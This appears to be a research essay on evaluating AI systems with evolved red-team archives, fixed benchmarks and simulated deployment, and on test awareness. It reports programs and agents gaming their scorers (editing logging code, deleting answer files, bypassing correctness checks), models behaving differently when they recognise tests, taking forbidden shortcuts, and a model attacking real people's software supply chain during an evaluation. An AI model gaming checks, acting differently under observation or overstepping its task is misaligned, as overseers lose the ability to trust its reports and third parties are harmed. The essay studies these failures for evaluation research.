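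Charles Ofria was studying small self-copying programs and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster. Ofria tested each mutant separately and eliminated those that copied faster than their parents. After a while, copying rates rose anyway. The test always used the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs. Ofria then varied the inputs, but some programs evolved to use their faster method only part of the time, so they sometimes passed the test. Finally, Ofria tracked copying rates along each line of descent and removed any program that would have outpaced its ancestors.

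These case reports don't show how often such exploits happen. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 stories from 90 submissions because they were surprising, and nobody counted the experiments without an exploit. Among the recent reports, Georgiev and colleagues don't say how many of their runs cheated, and agent 114 is one agent from one run. Bailey and colleagues measured how common cluttered problems became, but only for one model and one kind of mathematics.

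### Who could change the score, and who noticed

People wrote the scoring rule or chose the model that did the scoring in all of these cases. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), another study that used AlphaEvolve, describes designing scores that reflect the intended mathematics as the mathematician's job. What the search could change, and what revealed the exploit, varied more:

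| Case | What the search could change | What revealed the exploit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fooling images | The image | People looked at the images |
| Theorem practice | The problem, and indirectly the solver that trained on it | Researchers read the problems |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The code that logged tool use | The code change behind a perfect score |
| AlphaEvolve, integrals | The function | Impossibly high scores |
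| AlphaEvolve, guessing game | The questions to the oracle | Replies that contained the answer |
| Sakana AI | The kernel, which could bypass the correctness check | An outsider examined the kernels |
| GenProg | The files with the correct answers | A sudden crowd of perfect scores |
| Ofria's programs | Their behaviour during the test | Copying rates that kept rising |

Better isolation would have prevented some of these exploits. GenProg could have run its candidates without permission to delete the answers, and the Darwin Gödel Machine could have logged tool use outside the agent's own code. Isolation wouldn't have helped with the fooling images, the cluttered problems or the irregular functions, because in those cases the search only submitted entries and the scoring rule rewarded the wrong ones.

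Strange scores were a useful warning in several cases, but an archive of prompts rarely produces that warning. The search is meant to find prompts that make the target fail every time, so a perfect score doesn't look suspicious, and someone has to read the response to check whether the failure is real.

### One exploit in many cells

An archive can make a single weakness look like several. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' runs, one group of similar images filled the cells for three kinds of lizard, and another filled the cells for three kinds of small dog. This follows from storing an image in every cell where it beats the current best, then altering it to make more. Counting cells would therefore count each weakness three times. Other runs found different images for the same classes, so a single archive also missed some weaknesses.

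But sorting the images by class also showed that the classifier was hardest to fool on cats and dogs, which a search for one fooling image would have missed. The classifier had seen an unusually large number of cats and dogs in training, which may have made it more reliable. It also had many similar breeds to choose from, so an image that resembled one breed could split its confidence among several. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

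The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive has no cells, but it records each new agent's parent and what changed. Reviewers can therefore trace agent 114's score to the edit that removed the markers. The archive also helps an exploit spread, because the program is more likely to choose high-scoring agents as parents until they have many offspring.

None of these studies measured whether people notice exploits sooner with an archive than without one. Once people find an exploit, they can use the record of ancestry to check its relatives in other cells. After correcting the scorer, they also need to rescore the whole archive, or the old exploits will keep their places and continue to produce offspring.

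## Comparison with fixed benchmarks and hand-built red-team suites

The percentages from an evolved archive, a fixed benchmark and a hand-built red-team suite measure different things. None of them measures how often users run into a failure, which requires a sample of real use.

| Instrument | What its score measures | Best use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed benchmark | Share of a set list of tasks that the model completes | Comparing models on the same tasks |
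| Hand-built red-team suite | Share of specialists' requests that the model handles well | Checking for known dangers |
| Evolved archive | Share of the listed kinds of challenge for which a search found a failure | Finding new failures |
| Sample of real use | Share of ordinary requests on which the model fails | Estimating how often failures occur |

Developers already combine several evaluation methods. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists static tests for known risks, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing.

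### Why 92 failing cells are not a failure rate

Rainbow Teaming found prompts that made Llama 2-chat 7B fail in 92 of 100 archive cells, after several hundred attempts per cell. The model could still fail on only one in 10,000 ordinary requests. That would be the rate if 1% of real requests were of any kind the archive covers and the model failed on 1% of those (0.01 × 0.01).

A developer could get a rate by weighting the cells:

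failure rate in use = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Here w is the share of real requests that belong to a cell, and f is the share of those requests on which the model fails. The archive supplies neither number. One more cell has to cover the requests that fit none of the archive's other cells. The rate at which a cell's elite prompt makes the model fail can't be used as f, because the search kept that prompt for being the worst it found. Suppose a cell covers 1 in 1,000 requests and its elite makes the model fail nine times in ten. Using 0.9 for f would give 9 failures per 10,000 requests from this cell alone. If the model fails on only 1% of ordinary requests of that kind, the correct figure is 90 times lower.

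### Sampling from real use

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a more direct method. A program takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last reply, and has the new model write a replacement. A grader counts the bad replies to produce a forecast. After release, the same grader checks real conversations to test that forecast. OpenAI tried this on about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5-series models and 20 kinds of bad behaviour. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15.

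*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, also provides the best available evidence on whether tests selected for failure can predict how often a model will misbehave. It compared simulated deployment with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the rate of some bad behaviour changed by at least half after a release. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, while the challenging prompts did so in 7, about as well as a coin toss. The sample is small, and the prompts did not come from an archive search. But an archive selects for failure even more strongly, so there is little reason to expect it to predict better.

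For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. Its worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents this as a web search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. The same grader produced both the forecast and the check, so a consistent grading error would appear in both and go unnoticed.

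Outsiders can't sample a company's private conversations, but they can use public ones. Forecasts based on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data.

Sampling can't measure very rare failures. OpenAI puts the limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a sample of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing it. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from areas where failures are likely and correcting for the oversampling afterwards. An archive could identify those areas.

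Even with this correction, the overall failure rate can remain very uncertain. Suppose a model fails on 2% of risky requests, which make up 0.1% of all requests, and on 0.001% of the rest. Its overall failure rate is 3 in 100,000. A developer who tests 5,000 requests from each group would find about 100 failures in the risky group and probably none in the other. But zero failures in 5,000 tests is compatible with a failure rate as high as 0.06%, 20 times the true overall rate. The archive would help measure the known danger, but most of the uncertainty would come from the ordinary requests outside it.

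### Comparing scores when the tests change

If a suite changes with the model, a falling score may mean that the model got worse or that the tests got harder. Exam designers have the same problem when they write new questions every year. They keep some questions, called *anchor items*, the same from one edition to the next and use them to link the scores.

Item response theory provides the mathematics. Its simplest version gives each model an ability θ and each challenge a difficulty b:

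P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

A model has a 50% chance of passing a challenge whose difficulty equals its ability. Suppose the old model passed 73% of the old suite and the new model passed 27% of the new one. Both models also took the same anchor challenges, of which the old model passed 50% and the new model 73%. For simplicity, assume all challenges within a group are equally difficult, and set the anchors' difficulty at 0. The anchor results then give the old model an ability of 0 and the new model an ability of 1. Combining these abilities with the suite scores gives a difficulty of −1 for the old suite and 2 for the new one.

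| | Anchors (b = 0) | Old suite (b = −1) | New suite (b = 2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old model (θ = 0) | 50% | 73% | 12% (predicted) |
| New model (θ = 1) | 73% | 88% (predicted) | 27% |

The new model is better, but its score fell by 46 points because the tests became three units harder. The developer can check the two predictions by running the old suite on the new model and the new suite on the old model.

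Predictions based on a single ability score would probably fail for archives of attacks, because one number can't describe models with very different weaknesses. In Mitra's study of Gemma models, attacks evolved against one generation worked on another at most 7.9% of the time. Each generation would therefore look much safer on another's archive than on its own, so comparing two generations on one's archive would favour the other, whichever was really safer.

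The anchors should therefore come from a source that didn't select them against either model, and developers should keep them out of training. If the anchors leak and the new model passes 88% of them, its estimated ability rises to 2 and the estimated difficulty of the new suite rises to 3, although the true values haven't changed. Developers also need enough anchors to estimate the gain precisely. With 20 anchors, the estimated gain of 1 in the example has a standard error of about 0.67, so chance could explain it. With 200, the standard error is about 0.21.

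### When people wrote the adversarial tests

Before language models could write good challenges, researchers paid people to write them against the current model. In *Adversarial NLI* (2020), Nie, Williams and colleagues used a task in which a model reads a passage and decides whether it supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither. Writers received a passage and one of the three answers, and had to write a statement that fit the answer but that the model would misclassify. Other people checked the results. The researchers then trained a stronger model, partly on the new statements, and repeated the process for a total of three rounds.

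In the first round, the model disagreed with the writer on about 30% of the statements, and checkers confirmed that the model was wrong on about 18%. In the second round, against a stronger model, the figures were about 17% and 8%. The share of apparent failures that checkers confirmed fell from about six in ten to about half. Two rounds don't establish a trend, but we should expect this share to fall when real failures become rarer and writers make mistakes as often as before. The first round's test set contained only statements that had fooled the first model, so that model scored zero on it.

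Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues extended the approach to other language tasks, such as question answering and hate speech detection, with a website called Dynabench (2021). It was less clear whether training on adversarial data makes models better in general. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) found that models trained on adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial questions but worse on a varied collection of other test sets. Eric Wallace, Adina Williams and colleagues (2022) ran a longer experiment, with 20 rounds on a small set of passages. Models trained on the resulting adversarial examples made 26% fewer errors on a test curated by experts than models trained on ordinary examples. Two or three rounds may therefore be too few to judge a method that relies on repetition.

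### People and programs as attackers

Recent comparisons of human and automatic red-teaming mostly count successes. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) also compares success by type of challenge. Automation generally did better on challenges that required systematic exploration or pattern matching, while people sometimes did better on those that required creative reasoning. The paper compares sessions in which people attacked by hand with sessions in which they used a program, and people who write programs may already be more skilled attackers.

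*AutoRedTeamer* (2025) describes a system that combines human-devised attacks with attacks it devises itself. It succeeded 75% of the time with only the human attacks, 78% with only its own, and 82% or 86% with the two combined (the paper gives both figures). The gain from combining them suggests that each source contributed something the other lacked, but success rates don't show what each contributed.

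GPT-Red beat human attackers on scenarios that people had already chosen. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) argues that such comparisons leave out people whom the test's designers never considered. It compares this to medicine, where trials once excluded women. A trial could be sound for the patients it included and still miss harm to others. An archive has the same limitation. If its generator writes only in English, the search can fill every cell without finding a failure that occurs only in Swahili.

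A better comparison, which none of these studies made, would give people and an archive search the same model to test and the same budget, confirm the failures, and sort them by type to show which types only one side had found.

### What fixed suites do well

Scores on a fixed suite can be compared across models because every model faces the same challenges. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, say that traditional tests are designed for this controlled comparison, but note that the tests' prompts can be narrow or unrepresentative. A fixed suite also takes less computation to rerun. A hundred fixed prompts need a hundred responses per model, while Rainbow Teaming tried at least 32,000 candidates to fill a hundred cells and would have to search again for the next model. Outsiders can also find mistakes in a fixed suite if it is public.

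SWE-bench Verified shows how much this scrutiny can uncover. In the six months before February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out why, OpenAI ran the audit described earlier, in which at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks. In 35.5% of these tasks, the tests accepted only solutions with particular details that the task didn't require. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the task didn't mention. For example, one task described only one of the three faults that the original fix repaired in a mathematical function, but the tests checked all three. A further 5.1% of the tasks had other defects.

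The defective tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark. If no model could pass them legitimately, the maximum legitimate score would be about 84%, only three points above the best score at the time. The real maximum could be lower, because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 tasks.

Contamination makes scores near that ceiling hard to interpret, because a pass may reflect memory more than skill. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description didn't clearly ask for, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes.

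OpenAI identified several of the faulty tasks, so anyone can look them up. Publishing an archive would allow the same scrutiny, but its challenges might then enter training data. A developer could instead publish each generation when a new one replaces it, though this might still reveal some of the new suite if it includes reworded versions of old challenges.

### Tests that models recognise

A model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own behaviour as coming from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the runs in each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. The cues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py".

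Newer models often raise the possibility during a test that they are being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes how several properties that make models possible to oversee are weakening. In one of these tests, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

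A model's statements that it is being tested can also understate how often it recognizes a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites an earlier AISI result for Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified tests 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions.

Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. It seems to have done so somewhat for Opus 4.6, whose misbehaviour increased moderately when one internal representation of being tested was suppressed, according to a passage from Anthropic's system card quoted in the forum thread *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gave little indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or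 by how much.

A model can behave better or worse in a test than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of what the test measured shifted the results substantially in opposite directions. Some failures may therefore occur because the model guesses wrongly what the test is for.

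In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark "that measures agent behaviour". Claude Fable 5.2 then took a forbidden shortcut in 7% of runs instead of 34%, while the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. The line hints at what the benchmark measures, so the result may not conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's. peralice calls the work very tentative, and these figures come from one environment.

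If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its pass rate on a test suite can overstate how well it behaves in real use. Suppose the model recognises 96% of the challenges as tests and passes 99% of those, but passes only 80% of the rest. Its overall pass rate is 98%. If it mistakes only 5% of comparable situations in real use for tests, its pass rate there would be about 81%.

Selection could make an archive's challenges either harder or easier for the target to recognise as tests. If the target behaves well whenever it recognises a test, the search would probably favour challenges that look real, because those are the ones the target fails. It would probably favour artificial-looking challenges if the target instead misbehaves because it treats the situation as having no real consequences. Nobody seems to have tested which happens. A developer could find out by measuring how often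 the target takes elites for tests at different stages of a search, and by placing some of the challenges inside real conversations to see whether the target still fails them.

A failure counts even if the model thought the situation was artificial. During a security evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software supply chain of real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues later recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment. An archive should therefore keep these failures and record what the model believed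 about the test.
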